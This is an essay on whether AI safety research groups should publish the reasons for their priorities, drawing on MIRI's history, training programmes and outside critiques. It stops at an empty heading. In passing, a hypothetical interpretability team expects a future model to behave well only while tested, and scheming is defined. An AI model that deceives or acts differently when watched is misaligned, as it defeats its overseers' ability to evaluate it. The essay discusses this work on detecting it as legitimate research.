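# Should AI safety research groups publish the reasoning behind their research priorities?

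## What does it mean for a safety group to publish its strategy?

AI safety is research aimed at preventing advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it is alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Capabilities research, by contrast, makes AI systems more powerful, whatever its effect on safety. The two overlap because an insight into how a model works can help people control it or build a stronger one. Nonprofits, universities and AI companies all employ safety researchers, who regularly publish papers.

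AI safety groups publish papers, but they write much less about why they chose the problems in them. A group's research strategy is its set of beliefs about which problems matter, which approaches can work, and why it works on what it does. Every group has one, even if nobody there has written it down. Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson, writing for the research organisation Convergence, place strategy between values (what to aim for) and tactics (how to carry out a chosen plan). They argue that people who skip strategy still act on an implicit model of the world, and that in a young field such models are often wrong because they have received little thought and no outside feedback.

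### Results, projects, reasons and doubts

A group can be open about its work in four different ways. It can release its results, list its current projects, explain why it chose them, or state the beliefs that would change that choice.

A hypothetical team of six works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. They build probes, which are small classifiers meant to detect deceptive answers from a language model's internal activity. The team has published a paper showing that the probes caught most of the planted lies in one model and far fewer in another. Its website lists three projects: the probes, a shared dataset of deceptive answers, and a tool that an AI company could run before releasing a model. Someone could read both the paper and the list without learning why the team thinks this work is worth doing.

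The team's reasons would fill another page. The team expects that some future model will behave well whenever people are testing it, so behavioural tests could not settle whether it is safe, but a check on its internals might. The team also has a theory of change, which is the chain of steps by which its work should reduce risk. The probes have to keep working on larger models, a company has to adopt them, a probe has to raise an alarm before a release, and the company has to act on the alarm. Other reasons are more practical, since two of the six team members wrote their theses on probes and a funder offered money for the dataset.

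Now suppose the team privately thinks there is an even chance that probes will fail once developers train models against them, and would abandon the research direction its projects share if that happened twice. Suppose it has also lost faith in the dataset and keeps it going only because the grant runs until next summer. None of this is in the paper or on the website. It could be missing even from a candid page of reasons, because people can explain why they started something without mentioning what would make them stop. Yet this information is probably the most useful thing the team could write for a student about to spend a year building a similar dataset.

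Arguments about releasing results are usually about infohazards, true information that can cause harm if it spreads, in this field mostly by speeding up capabilities research or helping attackers. In the best-known case, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, decided in 2018 to keep its results internal unless someone chose to release them. Reasons can be hazardous too. Rozendal and colleagues warn that mapping possible catastrophes may give ideas to malicious or careless people, and that a published plan may reach someone who wants to obstruct it. Still, the invented team could explain its doubts about the dataset without revealing anything hazardous, so a policy on results does not settle whether to publish reasons.

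### Who writes and who reads

Nonprofits such as MIRI and Redwood Research live on donations and grants and pick their own problems. A safety team inside a company, like the one at Google DeepMind, picks problems within limits that its employer sets, and the employer may also have a say in what it publishes. An AI company taken as a whole, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, has a strategy that includes building the systems in question, so a full account of its safety priorities would have to explain part of its business too. (The companies' safety frameworks, their published rules for testing dangerous capabilities and responding to them, cover a slice of this.)

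The readers are just as varied. Newcomers choosing a first project (students, independent researchers and career changers) want to know what is worth a year of their time. Peers at other groups look for mistakes and for problems nobody is working on. Donors are deciding whether to fund the group. Staff want to know whether the plan they joined for has changed. Governments want to know whether they can rely on a company's account of the risks. A paragraph frank enough for a peer may alarm a donor, which caused much of the trouble when one small nonprofit tried to explain its strategy.

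### The Singularity Institute, 2011 to 2013

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. It renamed itself MIRI in January 2013 (MIRI, 2013), after selling its annual conference, the Singularity Summit. It was mainly interested in "Friendly AI", an early term for an AI with stable goals that benefit humanity.

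The Singularity Institute published its *Strategic Plan* (2011) in August 2011 as part of an effort to become more transparent. The plan is mostly a list of projects that runs for several pages, including looking for researchers at mathematics olympiads, finding corporate sponsors for the Summit, and publishing a whistleblower policy. Its reasons are brief. For example, published research would advance the mission and raise the institute's credibility, which would help with fundraising. Nearly all the conditions in the plan concern money. If yearly fundraising rose by a sustained $500,000, the institute would hire two more full-time researchers. The plan includes no finding that would lead the institute to give up on Friendly AI or on anything else. Someone later added a line to the web page announcing the plan, MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011),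 marking it as obsolete and pointing to the priorities for 2013 without explaining what had changed.

Even so, readers were grateful. Commenting on *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011*, an announcement on the discussion site LessWrong, one donor wrote that they had not meant to give again that year, but the steps towards transparency had changed their mind and they had just sent another $500. Another reader thanked the institute but noted that the plan left a choice unexplained. The institute would hand rationality training to a new organisation so that it could focus on Friendly AI, yet it would keep the Summit. The commenter pointed out that a slightly uncharitable reader would guess the reason was office politics. The institute answered that it might spin off the Summit one day too. The commenter replied that this missed the point, because they had no view on the Summit and wanted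 the document to explain the choice so that nobody would need to ask.

In the following months, Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, made a more demanding request. Dai asked the institute to publish the reasons for every major strategic decision and the measures by which it judged its own initiatives, and suggested board minutes as one way to do this. Dai feared that the institute, if it ever had enough money and a competent team, would start building a Friendly AI without properly weighing the costs and benefits or reconsidering the decision as evidence came in.

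Carl Shulman, a researcher at the institute, liked the general idea but opposed publishing the minutes. He argued that people who know outsiders will read the record stop speaking frankly about the weaknesses of a possible speaker or hire. Another commenter predicted that the real discussion would happen informally before the meeting and the minutes would not reflect it. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director at the time, agreed with Shulman and added that decisions published without the arguments for them look arbitrary. Staff would have to spend a lot of time supplying those arguments or face heavy criticism. Muehlhauser said the arguments were scattered across dozens of conversations, most of them outside the boardroom.

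Dai then listed four benefits of writing the arguments down: other people might start to think strategically about their own choices, outsiders could catch errors, donors could see that the decisions were well reasoned, and everyone working on such risks could trade ideas more easily. Muehlhauser accepted the aim but doubted it was worth the effort. He predicted more benefit from an hour each with Paul Christiano and Nick Bostrom, two well-informed thinkers on the subject, than from four hours spent on a write-up for passers-by to comment on. That may well have been true, but it addresses only Dai's point about errors, since those conversations would not help donors or strangers planning their own work.

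Muehlhauser also worried about sounding crazy to people who lacked the background. He compared this to the experience of the cartoonist Scott Adams, who had found that one disagreeable blog post could drive away a reader who had liked nine others. Anna Salamon, a colleague, was blunter, admitting that it had been an excuse to say that explaining strategy would take too long. Salamon had actually wanted to avoid alienating people and starting conflicts with unpredictable outcomes. Two readers, neither of whom had seen the strategies, disagreed about what this admission implied. One took it badly and replied that it forces everyone to imagine what horrible strategies the institute must be considering. The other sensibly objected that almost any view on so large a subject will upset somebody, so people could learn almost nothing from the remark.

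Professional donors who criticized the institute had met the same difficulty. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the institute in May 2012. Muehlhauser read a draft and conceded that each complaint was either correct or mistaken in a way the institute had never explained "in clear argumentative writing". He thought the complaints about the institute's past competence were correct, and that the one about "tool" AI, meaning AI that gives advice but takes no action of its own, still needed a clear written answer.

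In *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?* (2012), Wei Dai worried that even a team set up only to study whether Friendly AI was feasible might become too attached to the project to recommend stopping. Dai wrote that the post was partly meant to draw the institute's staff into giving their views. In a later exchange, Dai asked how MIRI would get everyone to stop if it came to think the attempt too dangerous after spending years making the problems popular. Dai was asking which beliefs would change MIRI's choice, but got no direct public answer. Muehlhauser acknowledged the point and proposed an in-person conversation with Yudkowsky.

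By 2013 Muehlhauser was openly describing MIRI's backlog of unwritten strategy arguments. Discussion at its strategy meetings soon turned to arguments that Yudkowsky and Shulman had known for at least five years but that, as far as he knew, nobody had written down. There was too much to write, other projects often seemed more valuable, and people hesitated to put their names to half-finished reasoning. Muehlhauser had been pushing for write-ups since he arrived in April 2011. More pay would not have made the two experts write faster, and paying other people to interview them mostly failed. Muehlhauser could interview them more successfully himself, but he also had an organisation to run.

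MIRI called the missing work expository research. MIRI's *2013 in Review Strategic and Expository Research* (2014) distinguishes it from strategic research and describes it as consolidating and clarifying what researchers have already worked out, which counts as research because explaining ideas well often requires so much of it. In its strategy post for the year, MIRI (2013) had decided to invest little in exposition, partly because Bostrom was about to publish a book on the subject. The same post explained that strategic research would also get a minority of the budget because few people could do it, and others found it hard to catch up when most of the existing analysis was not clearly written up. Dai noticed that the unwritten arguments kept new people out, and that the resulting shortage of people then became a reason to spend less. Dai also objected that outsiders need only catch up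 with what is public to add something to it, and that MIRI was discouraging them by suggesting otherwise.

Muehlhauser's remedy was to lower the standard and post quick, rough thoughts. MIRI also tried another format that took little effort. On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed MIRI's strategy with Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt (then a graduate student in computer science) and Dario Amodei (then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics and now the head of Anthropic). MIRI (2014) published a 62-page edited transcript with a summary of where the participants disagreed. The transcript contains the kind of reasoning that the 2011 plan lacked. In Open Philanthropy's copy, *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, Muehlhauser explains why MIRI turned from strategy research to technical research at the start of that year. One reason was that nobody else would make the technical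 progress. A larger one was that Muehlhauser expected certain strategic insights to come only from doing the technical work. Muehlhauser adds that Yudkowsky's reasons were somewhat different, a detail that a list of projects would not have shown.

Gaps in the record still lead people close to MIRI to argue over what its strategy was. Wei Dai returned to the dispute in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). Dai remembered it being common knowledge on LessWrong twelve years earlier that MIRI planned to build a world-altering Friendly AI itself, but it took a search to establish that MIRI had ever planned this. One commenter, who had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, remembered a plan to make technical progress and build up a research field. Others supported Dai with a video and texts from as far back as 2001. Some of the disagreement is surely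 about emphasis, and MIRI's plans did shift over the years.

Muehlhauser never really disputed that more of the reasoning ought to be public. The disagreement was about the drawbacks of publishing and the form it should take. The experience of Open Philanthropy, a funder that publishes explanations of its own grants, suggests that the time required is a real drawback. It found that a piece could take weeks or months to get from draft to publication, but still judged the effort worthwhile. A safety group therefore has to decide whether to publish its reasons at all, given the hours it takes, the readers it may put off and the occasional infohazard. It also has to decide how to publish them, since minutes, a transcript, a rough post and a polished paper take very different amounts of work and are useful to different people.

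## How can unexplained priorities send newcomers to unhelpful projects?

Newcomers can benefit more than most readers from a group's written reasons because they have few other ways to learn them. Anyone on the hypothetical probe team could have persuaded a student in five minutes not to copy its dataset, but the student does not know anyone there.

Newcomers work out what matters from the papers that respected groups publish. Those papers lag behind the groups' current views, and the groups rarely announce their doubts. As a result, some newcomers extend work that the groups no longer value, while others spend months arriving at an objection that people in the field already know.

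Beginners can reasonably start from papers. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, recommends this in *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025), a guide for people entering that field. Nanda tells beginners not to worry about lacking research taste, the intuitions that help experienced researchers tell promising ideas from poor ones. At first, they can get by with making a small extension to a published paper or taking a problem from a mentor. This is good advice for learning the craft, but a beginner who extends a paper also inherits its authors' view of what was worth doing when they chose the project.

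That view can go out of date quickly. ARENA, a London programme that teaches technical safety research in about five weeks, warns that leading methods can become obsolete "within a matter of months". In *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research complains that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. Researchers get round that delay by posting drafts online, but they seldom go back to a two-year-old paper to add that they have since moved on.

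People mostly share doubts in conversation. The interviewer behind *Big Picture AI Safety*, one of several third-party surveys of the field, questioned 17 experts because many of their views existed only in their heads and in "lunchtime conversations". Participants in ARENA's June 2026 course also learned most about the wider field over lunch, and one especially valued finding out "what people seem to think is important". But 571 people had applied for that course and only 26 finished it, so most applicants were not there for those conversations. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has asked safety researchers outside universities why they do not publish in the usual academic venues. One common answer, Transformer reports, was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

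Interpretability partly illustrates the lag. In July 2025 Robert Wiblin interviewed Nanda about sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's internal activity into features that people can try to name. They had been the field's biggest bet and had fallen short of early expectations. Nanda also thought that interpretability was probably too popular compared with other alignment research. Six months later ARENA was still teaching sparse autoencoders, and 15 of its 29 participants picked interpretability as their favourite part of the course. The organisers then added newer methods. In June one participant asked whether interpretability still deserved so much emphasis, given the industry's changing priorities.

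Nanda's guide appeared two months after the interview and still listed using sparse autoencoders among the essential skills. This suggests that a doubt can take a while to change what beginners learn, even after a leading researcher has voiced it in public. It would be a stretch to call this harm, though, because a method can prove less useful than researchers hoped and still be worth a few days' practice.

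### The costs of unwritten reasoning

In a LessWrong debate over whether safety researchers should talk openly about how soon they expect human-level AI, one commenter listed four harms of keeping such reasoning unwritten. Safety researchers are more likely to be wrong, and therefore to do less relevant research. People across the field waste effort trying to rederive the arguments and work out whom to trust. It becomes harder to build common knowledge, which everyone knows and knows that the others know, and harder to coordinate on the basis of it. Finally, the field loses credibility with outsiders, including other AI researchers.

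When priorities go unexplained, newcomers waste the most effort, because established researchers can ask each other for the reasons. The lack of common knowledge also hurts newcomers. Two students may each suspect that a dataset is a dead end but keep working on it, because each sees the other doing the same and assumes the other knows a reason to continue.

A more experienced participant in the same argument pointed out that if someone has five reasons for a position but can safely share only three, readers may assume those three are the whole case. The participant was defending private discussion of forecasts, but the point applies equally to research priorities. If the probe team explained why internal checks matter but left out that the dataset was still maintained because of a grant, the student would start the year more confident without being better informed.

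A group that publishes its doubts prevents repeated work only if the newcomers choosing projects come across them. Transformer reports that some academic researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language, are frustrated with interpretability trainees who "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. These methods were already public, but the trainees missed them because they paid little attention to the academic venues where such work appears.

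### What training programmes know about how newcomers choose

The training programmes' reports from 2025 and 2026 contain little about why people choose their projects. When ARENA surveyed the 26 people who finished in June, 18 said their career goals had shifted at least partly. The report does not cover whether they had changed their minds about research topics, or what had persuaded them. MATS, a fellowship that pairs about 120 people per cohort with experienced mentors, surveyed its alumni in 2025 and received 123 replies. The results cover jobs, publications, funding and what people thought they had gained from the fellowship, but not why they picked their topics. None of these reports counts newcomers working on a direction that its originators had abandoned, so they cannot show how common the problem is.

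MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, an analysis of the fellowship's summer 2026 intake, is the closest thing to data on how newcomers choose research projects. About 2,200 people applied, and 1,059 reached the stage of choosing among research streams, each run by particular mentors. Of the 108 who accepted an offer, 40 joined their first choice and 66 joined one of their top three. People often got a stream they wanted, but these figures don't show why they wanted it. They could have been following a paper, a famous name or a friend's advice.

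A newcomer inside a programme is largely choosing a mentor. In MATS's Summer 2025 programme, fellows developed their research directions with their mentors. Applicants to SPAR, a part-time programme that does not require research experience, could choose from more than 130 projects in spring 2026. A mentor can warn a beginner off an abandoned idea, which weakens the newcomer argument for newcomers who have a mentor. Still, mentors presumably believe in the projects they offer, so a beginner may hear only one side. MATS made about 120 offers, which left roughly 19 of every 20 applicants without a place. Some of them will have found a mentor elsewhere, but the rest have to rely on whatever is public.

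In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a 2026 article about professionals trying to enter the field, one interviewee with a decade of experience in product work recalls being told to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what kind of project would count. This is a single anecdote, and the person was trying to impress employers, which is a slightly different problem from choosing useful research. But employers do seem to want newcomers to understand strategy. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and its recommendations include teaching researchers which threats are plausible, which agendas address them and what assumptions lie behind each approach, all of which a good account of a group's reasons would contain.

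Choosing badly may also do a beginner less harm than the argument assumes. Nanda recommends that people start with two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each, and thinks it can be healthy to chase an exciting idea once or twice and discover that it was wrong. A student who builds a useless dataset still learns how to build one. Nanda also warns against searching so long for the best possible project that no project gets started. One reader of the guide recognised this habit and described repeatedly following links to an article that recommended something else, half-deciding to switch, and then finding another article. If more groups had explained their priorities, that reader might have hesitated even more.

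### Deference and herding

A published explanation can also make newcomers' choices worse. Newcomers often cannot judge a group's argument for themselves, so they are prone to defer to the group and adopt its conclusion without checking the argument. If a famous group writes that probes are a dead end, many readers will remember the verdict and forget the reasons. Newcomers who chose on their own would at least make different mistakes. If they all trust the same explanation, they may all abandon probes, and if the group is wrong, hardly anyone will be left working on probes to find out.

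Newcomers already crowd into the same areas. At the MATS programme of winter 2023–24, 52% of the presentations featured interpretability research. Transformer reports that safety research is concentrated in a few small clusters, and that Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in interpretability "misguided". Hendrycks blamed "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". If he is right, newcomers were responding to leaders' opinions and available funding, which people can learn about without reading anyone's strategy. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two academics who study language models, gave more practical reasons for the field's popularity: students need advisors, funders need people to give grants to, and there is free pizza.

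Newcomers can defer to a group's list of publications as easily as to an essay explaining its priorities, and the list gives them less to check. Withholding the reasoning therefore does not protect them from deference. *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into* describes the habit of adopting a senior researcher's agenda without understanding how it would help solve the larger problem. People who do this also struggle with the research, because they do not know what constraints a solution has to meet. A written theory of change would help them. For example, a student who knows that a group's probes have to keep working on larger models can see why a dataset that works with only one small model is of little use.

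Shared mistakes are still a serious worry. Transformer quotes researchers who fear "groupthink" in the study of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. They note that a small, overlapping set of authors writes most of the papers claiming to find such behaviour, and they compare the field to research on ape language fifty years ago, when hopeful scientists read too much into what the animals did. If such a group has a blind spot, a persuasive account of its reasoning could pass that blind spot on to new researchers, or it could let an outsider notice it. The outcome depends a lot on who reads the account, and beginners are badly placed to notice the blind spot.

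A training programme can counter herding more directly by changing the options newcomers have, which doesn't require them to evaluate anyone's strategy. MATS, for example, chose some of its mentors for winter 2024–25 partly because they would make the research more varied.

Some people want to go much further than having each group explain its own priorities. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum with a background in entrepreneurship asked about 30 people at a conference what the overall plan for AI safety was and found no agreement. The contributor proposed a single, short, public plan for the whole field, so that everyone could ask whether AI would be safe if their own project succeeded completely. Often it would not be. For example, even with a perfect method for controlling a misaligned model, someone would still have to make every developer use it. The contributor feared that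 without a shared plan, people would be like a carpenter who spends months on a beautiful door for a building that turns out to have no walls.

The plan could be revised, but only if critics offered something better. The contributor thought even a flawed plan would help, because people could see from its gaps where to work, but admitted to being new to AI safety and to having searched only lightly for existing plans. A commenter gave some evidence that the scheme might not work. On a website where people already post and rate such plans, only one had a score above zero.

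A single plan would save newcomers a lot of searching, but if it were wrong, it would be about the worst possible arrangement. The contributor recognised this danger and replied that if spreading out is the best approach, it should be part of the plan. That is fair, but someone would still have to decide how many people should work on the unpopular ideas, and persuade newcomers to join them when the same page shows which idea is the favourite.

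Shared agendas for part of the field carry less of this risk. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), by researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, and Irregular, an AI security company, gives a preliminary list of 60 possible projects. A newcomer who sees 60 options is less likely to choose the same project as many others. However, only five of the 30 experts invited took part in the initial interviews that informed the list, and nobody recorded or transcribed the conversations. Newcomers can learn from such a list what some experts want done, but they would also need the reasons to tell which projects might soon stop being useful.

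### A worked example

A hypothetical example helps show when a write-up would be worth a group's time. Suppose 100 newcomers are choosing projects, and 20 of them are about to spend six months each on a direction that the probe team has privately dropped. The team publishes its reasons, and two of the 20 change their plans. If the team was right to drop the direction, the write-up has saved 12 person-months.

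The team might be wrong. If it is right 70% of the time, and steering someone away from a good direction wastes the same 12 months that steering them away from a bad one saves, the expected gain is 70% of 12 months minus 30% of 12 months, or 4.8 months.

Suppose writing the account takes a senior researcher three weeks, and a senior week is worth five junior ones. Five is a guess, but there is some basis for a high ratio, since the people MATS interviewed described a shortage of senior researchers able to supervise others. The account would then take the equivalent of 15 junior weeks, or about 3.5 months, which leaves a net gain of about 1.3 months.

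If *p* is the chance that the team is right, the expected gain before costs is 12*p* − 12(1 − *p*), or 12(2*p* − 1). Setting this equal to 3.5 gives a *p* of about 0.65, so the team has to be right about 65% of the time to break even. At 70%, it comes out only slightly ahead. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Net gain in person-months | Accuracy needed to break even |
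|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.3 | 65% |
| The write-up redirects one person, not two | −1.1 | 79% |
| 200 newcomers are choosing, not 100 | 6.1 | 57% |
| Writing takes one senior week, not three | 3.6 | 55% |
| A wrong redirection costs twice as much | −2.3 | 76% |
| A wrong redirection costs half as much | 3.1 | 53% |
| Each project takes 1.5 months, not six | −2.3 | Cannot break even |

It matters a great deal how many people change course and how much time each saves, and nobody has good figures for either. Saving six months is realistic for some newcomers, such as those on the funded extensions of six to 12 months that MATS offers after its main programme. Others have much less time to save. A SPAR project lasts about three months at five to 20 hours a week, so even the busiest participant does only about a month and a half of full-time work. If everyone in the example were on a project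 of that size, two redirections would save three months at most, and the write-up would take more time than it saved even if the team were always right.

The harm from a wrong redirection is just as uncertain. A student who leaves one promising direction for another loses very little, but the loss is much greater if that student was one of the few people who would have made the neglected idea work.

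The average also doesn't show that the write-up either saves 12 months or wastes 12, because both redirected newcomers relied on the same judgement. With only 10% redirected, 18 people stay in the direction and may well discover the mistake if the team was wrong. A write-up that persuaded 90% would have an expected gain of about 43 months before costs, but would leave only two people to discover a mistake. Herding is therefore mainly a problem for famous groups that write convincingly, whose accounts could also save newcomers the most time.

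The 70% estimate may be too low if the team trained models against its probes and watched the probes fail, but it could be too high if the team is only predicting that they will fail. Readers can tell which is true only if the team explains its reasoning, and some of them will then ignore bad advice. If the two newcomers could spot half of the team's mistaken verdicts and carry on with their original plans, the expected gain before costs would rise from 4.8 months to 6.6.

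## How do outsiders learn a group's reasoning when it is not written down?

When a group does not publish its reasoning, outsiders try to reconstruct it. They survey the field from public documents, interview staff, publish critiques, or rely on what a founder told them in conversation. All of these methods yield some information, but they work best for people who already know someone at the group.

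### Surveys of the field

In 2022, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland tried to explain the work of the whole field in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*. They wrote that no good source of this kind existed, despite a clear need for one. They spent about 75 hours on theirs, and Larsen did about 85% of the writing and supplied most of the opinions. They expected to get some things wrong and were counting on readers to correct them.

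Since 2023, outsiders have been able to consult a yearly survey of the field, the Shallow review. When its compilers began, they complained that most existing maps were too old to use and that people had no common knowledge of what others had abandoned, or why. For the 2024 edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, technicalities, Stag and colleagues (2024), some of them using pseudonyms, spent about an hour on each entry. The latest edition, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), took about two hours per entry and has around 800 links, up from about 200 in 2023.

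To find papers, the team collected more than 3,000 links from archives, forums, newsletters and Twitter, used a language model to filter and sort them, and then went through them by hand. Ten friends in the field reviewed a draft of about 80 pages, and the team asked another 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best. The team had about 70 research agendas to cover, so the entries would have taken around 140 hours, not counting the collecting, checking and editing.

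A search for papers turns up few reasons, though. Arb Research used only public information and admits that it mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning work people can already write a paper about. Its entries for three leading companies each include a line for the public alignment agenda. Google DeepMind's lists a long paper on its approach, and Anthropic's lists several documents, one of which the compilers label "an old vague view". OpenAI's reads "None", with a note that one of its researchers, Boaz Barak, offers personal views.

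OpenAI may not have a single set of reasons to find. Arb Research warns that the company is difficult to model as one agent, and quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that researchers are going to work on what they're going to work on. An outsider who infers a single strategy from OpenAI's papers might therefore describe one that nobody there believes in.

The compilers also had to guess which alignment problems each agenda would help with if it succeeded, and how optimistic its researchers were. For the broad family of methods that adjust a model by trial and error, they supplied a theory of change that is a series of assumptions, such as that dangerous capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment, and that ends with "Maybe assume that thoughts are translucent."

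The survey Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety has nearly identical text on its web pages for two quite different techniques. *Inoculation prompting* (2025) covers prompting a model to misbehave mildly in training so that it does not pick up a wider habit of misbehaving. *Inference-time* (2025) covers steering, which means altering a model's internal activity while it runs. Someone might well take up steering because they doubt that a model's thoughts are translucent. A newcomer who read only the steering page would come away with a reason that the people doing the work may not hold.

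Other mistakes were easier to spot. A commenter from AE Studio, a company whose work appears in the survey, pointed out that all three papers listed under its approach had made-up titles, although the links led to real work. The one critique listed there did not exist, and its link was a placeholder. The commenter suspected that a language model was responsible and could not tell how many other entries had the same problem. So Larsen and Lifland's principle worked, in that a wrong answer attracted somebody who knew the right one. But a slightly wrong account of why researchers wrote a paper is harder for them to notice than a false title, and more tedious to correct.

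Assessing a research agenda properly takes far longer than two hours. In the comments on an earlier edition, one person said they had written about three assessments of other people's technical agendas, and that each took something like 100 hours just to state clearly why they disagreed. Another commenter said it is often unclear what two camps disagree about, or whether they mean the same thing by the same words. A third proposed that researchers each keep a short document about their own agenda, with an editor nudging them to update it, which amounts to asking the groups to publish their reasoning.

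### Asking the staff

Early in 2023 Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg was deciding whether to join Anthropic's operations team and wanted to understand the company's strategy first. Dixon-Luinenburg read several of its papers, talked to people inside and outside the company, and published what the staff had said so that others facing a similar choice could use it. Dixon-Luinenburg planned to share personal conclusions in a second post.

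The staff said the company meant to be one of the "top players", working with models about as advanced as those of OpenAI and DeepMind. Such models were expensive, so the company needed investors and, eventually, products. As Dixon-Luinenburg understood it, the leadership thought nobody could solve alignment separately from developing advanced AI, and that this made it worth the risk of joining the competition and perhaps speeding it up.

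Readers were grateful for the post, but some still wanted to know what the strategy was, including one who reread it and could not say. That reader wanted to know what endpoint Anthropic was aiming for, and wanted a strategy specific enough to rule out much of what the company might otherwise do. This seems a fair test. An outsider cannot predict much from "Stay competitive and do safety research", because it is compatible with releasing a model next month or holding it back for a year.

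Another reader summarised the plan and agreed with most of it, but could not see why the research required the most advanced models. They had never seen a list of behaviours that appear only in large models and matter enough to justify the risk. Dixon-Luinenburg, who could pass on the staff's conclusions but was not well placed to defend them under questioning, replied that some of Anthropic's training methods seemed to depend on such behaviours and hoped that someone more knowledgeable would join in.

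Staff had also listed safeguards that they thought kept the company from going wrong, including a culture that takes doubts seriously. One reader asked whether that meant doubts could change the overall strategy or that managers listened politely until the doubter gave up. Dixon-Luinenburg thought it had been somewhere in between. The team had delayed some decisions until it dealt with people's doubts, but it was hard to tell whether the doubts had changed what it decided. People who choose to work at Anthropic also probably accepted its premises before they joined, so interviewing them is a poor way to find flaws in those premises.

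People also disagreed about the post's description of Anthropic's founders as having led safety and policy work at OpenAI. A commenter called this misleading because Dario Amodei's LinkedIn profile shows that he led the safety team only from 2016 to 2018 and then directed research, which included leading the effort to build GPT-2 and GPT-3. Someone else thought the description was accurate. It was, but it left out Amodei's work on those models, which a sceptic would most want to know about.

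Before Anthropic published a general statement of its views on safety, readers speculated about why it was silent. One offered a "wild guess" that the founders had made peace with OpenAI by agreeing to stay quiet for a while.

Even working at a group does not guarantee learning its reasoning. An intern who spent part of 2023 at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, heard on arrival that it was pursuing cognitive emulation, a plan to build AI systems out of small steps that people can check. The work the intern saw did not fit that description. The intern eventually concluded that the technical plan was one part, and perhaps not the central part, of a larger effort to change how politicians and the public think about AI development. The ideas behind this effort came up in scattered discussions, but nobody had set them out in full. About six months later, the intern published a write-up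 of them, which Conjecture's staff had commented on in draft. One reader said they had understood the company's plan mostly as the technical agenda, and now found it much more coherent.

### Anonymous critics

That misunderstanding matters for a critique of Conjecture that an anonymous group calling itself Omega published in June 2023, when outsiders still knew Conjecture mainly for its research. Omega, which included experienced alignment researchers, had published its first critique in March, about Redwood Research. Redwood was founded in 2021 and had already received just over $21 million, a third of it to run a shared office.

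Omega complained that Redwood had never written up a significant part of its research and had published much of the rest only on the Alignment Forum, a website that few machine-learning researchers outside the safety community read. Omega's explanation was that Redwood had little need to make its work understandable to evaluators it didn't know, because its main funder, Open Philanthropy, already knew the group's plans through staff working in the same office and close ties to Redwood's board. Omega estimated that writing up research would take perhaps 10–20% of a project's time and thought that most research worth doing was worth that extra time.

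Newcomers could also learn about Redwood's plans from the critique. Omega reported that Redwood, which had temporarily brought in 30 to 50 junior people to work on interpretability, did not intend to pursue that agenda beyond the next six months. This is close to the risk described in the argument about newcomers, though Omega did not establish whether Redwood already expected to end this work when it recruited them.

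Redwood gave feedback on a draft and privately disputed a claim that its leaders did not treat work culture as a priority. The most informative public reply came from Jacob Steinhardt, by then a professor and an adviser to Redwood. It concerned a project in which Redwood had tried to train a language model never to continue a story with somebody getting injured. Omega had called the project's failure "wholly unsurprising", as researchers had been failing at similar problems for almost a decade. Steinhardt answered that any ambitious project that fails can be made to look doomed in hindsight. He thought the problem was well chosen, but that the team should have taken a month or two, not several, to realise that its approaches were not working. It had also pursued two ambitious goals at once, one of which it had included somewhat arbitrarily.

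A student planning a similar project could learn a lot from that comment. Steinhardt wrote it because he thought the critics had drawn the wrong lesson. The critics replied that they had not meant to fault the choice of problem and would make that clearer. Some of them also came to think more highly of one of Redwood's leaders as a researcher. Criticism can therefore draw out reasoning that a polite request would not, but in this case it depended on a well-informed person having the time and freedom to answer.

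Conjecture's case went worse. The company had raised about $10 million and had at least 22 employees. Omega thought its research was weak and that its posts often didn't make clear what the researchers assumed or how confident they were. Readers had asked for a concrete research path for cognitive emulation and for the strategic assumptions behind it. Conjecture, which was withholding some details under its secrecy rules, had not answered them. If the intern understood the company correctly, Omega was judging it largely as a research laboratory when much of its effort went into changing public debate. Omega knew about the company's work with journalists and policymakers but had no written strategy explaining how that work and the research fitted together.

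Conjecture called the critique "a hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point. It believed most of the content came from a private channel in August 2022, where it had discussed its plans with the FTX Future Fund and about 15 people who could recommend grants. Conjecture said those conversations were a deeper audit than almost any other safety organisation had gone through, and complained that the process had given it a reputation for not being open. It offered to publish the whole exchange if the other participants agreed, and to help create a questionnaire for every AI organisation to answer.

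Omega replied that more than 90% of the post came from public information and its own impressions. It softened the tone and removed one private conversation and the details of Conjecture's growth plans. Conjecture's complaint still shows an important problem with sharing reasoning privately, because Conjecture had explained itself at length to a few influential people and everybody else had to rely on those people's opinions of it.

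The most serious allegations against Conjecture were also the hardest to check. Omega had heard from confidential sources that Conjecture gave investors a much more product-focused account of its plans than it gave the safety community. A commenter said current and former employees had told them that Conjecture's chief executive had been very direct with investors about reducing catastrophic risk. Neither Omega nor the commenter could share the evidence, so outsiders have no good way to decide between the two accounts. Omega acknowledged that the secrecy also made it difficult for Conjecture to respond to some of the claims.

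### Private assurances

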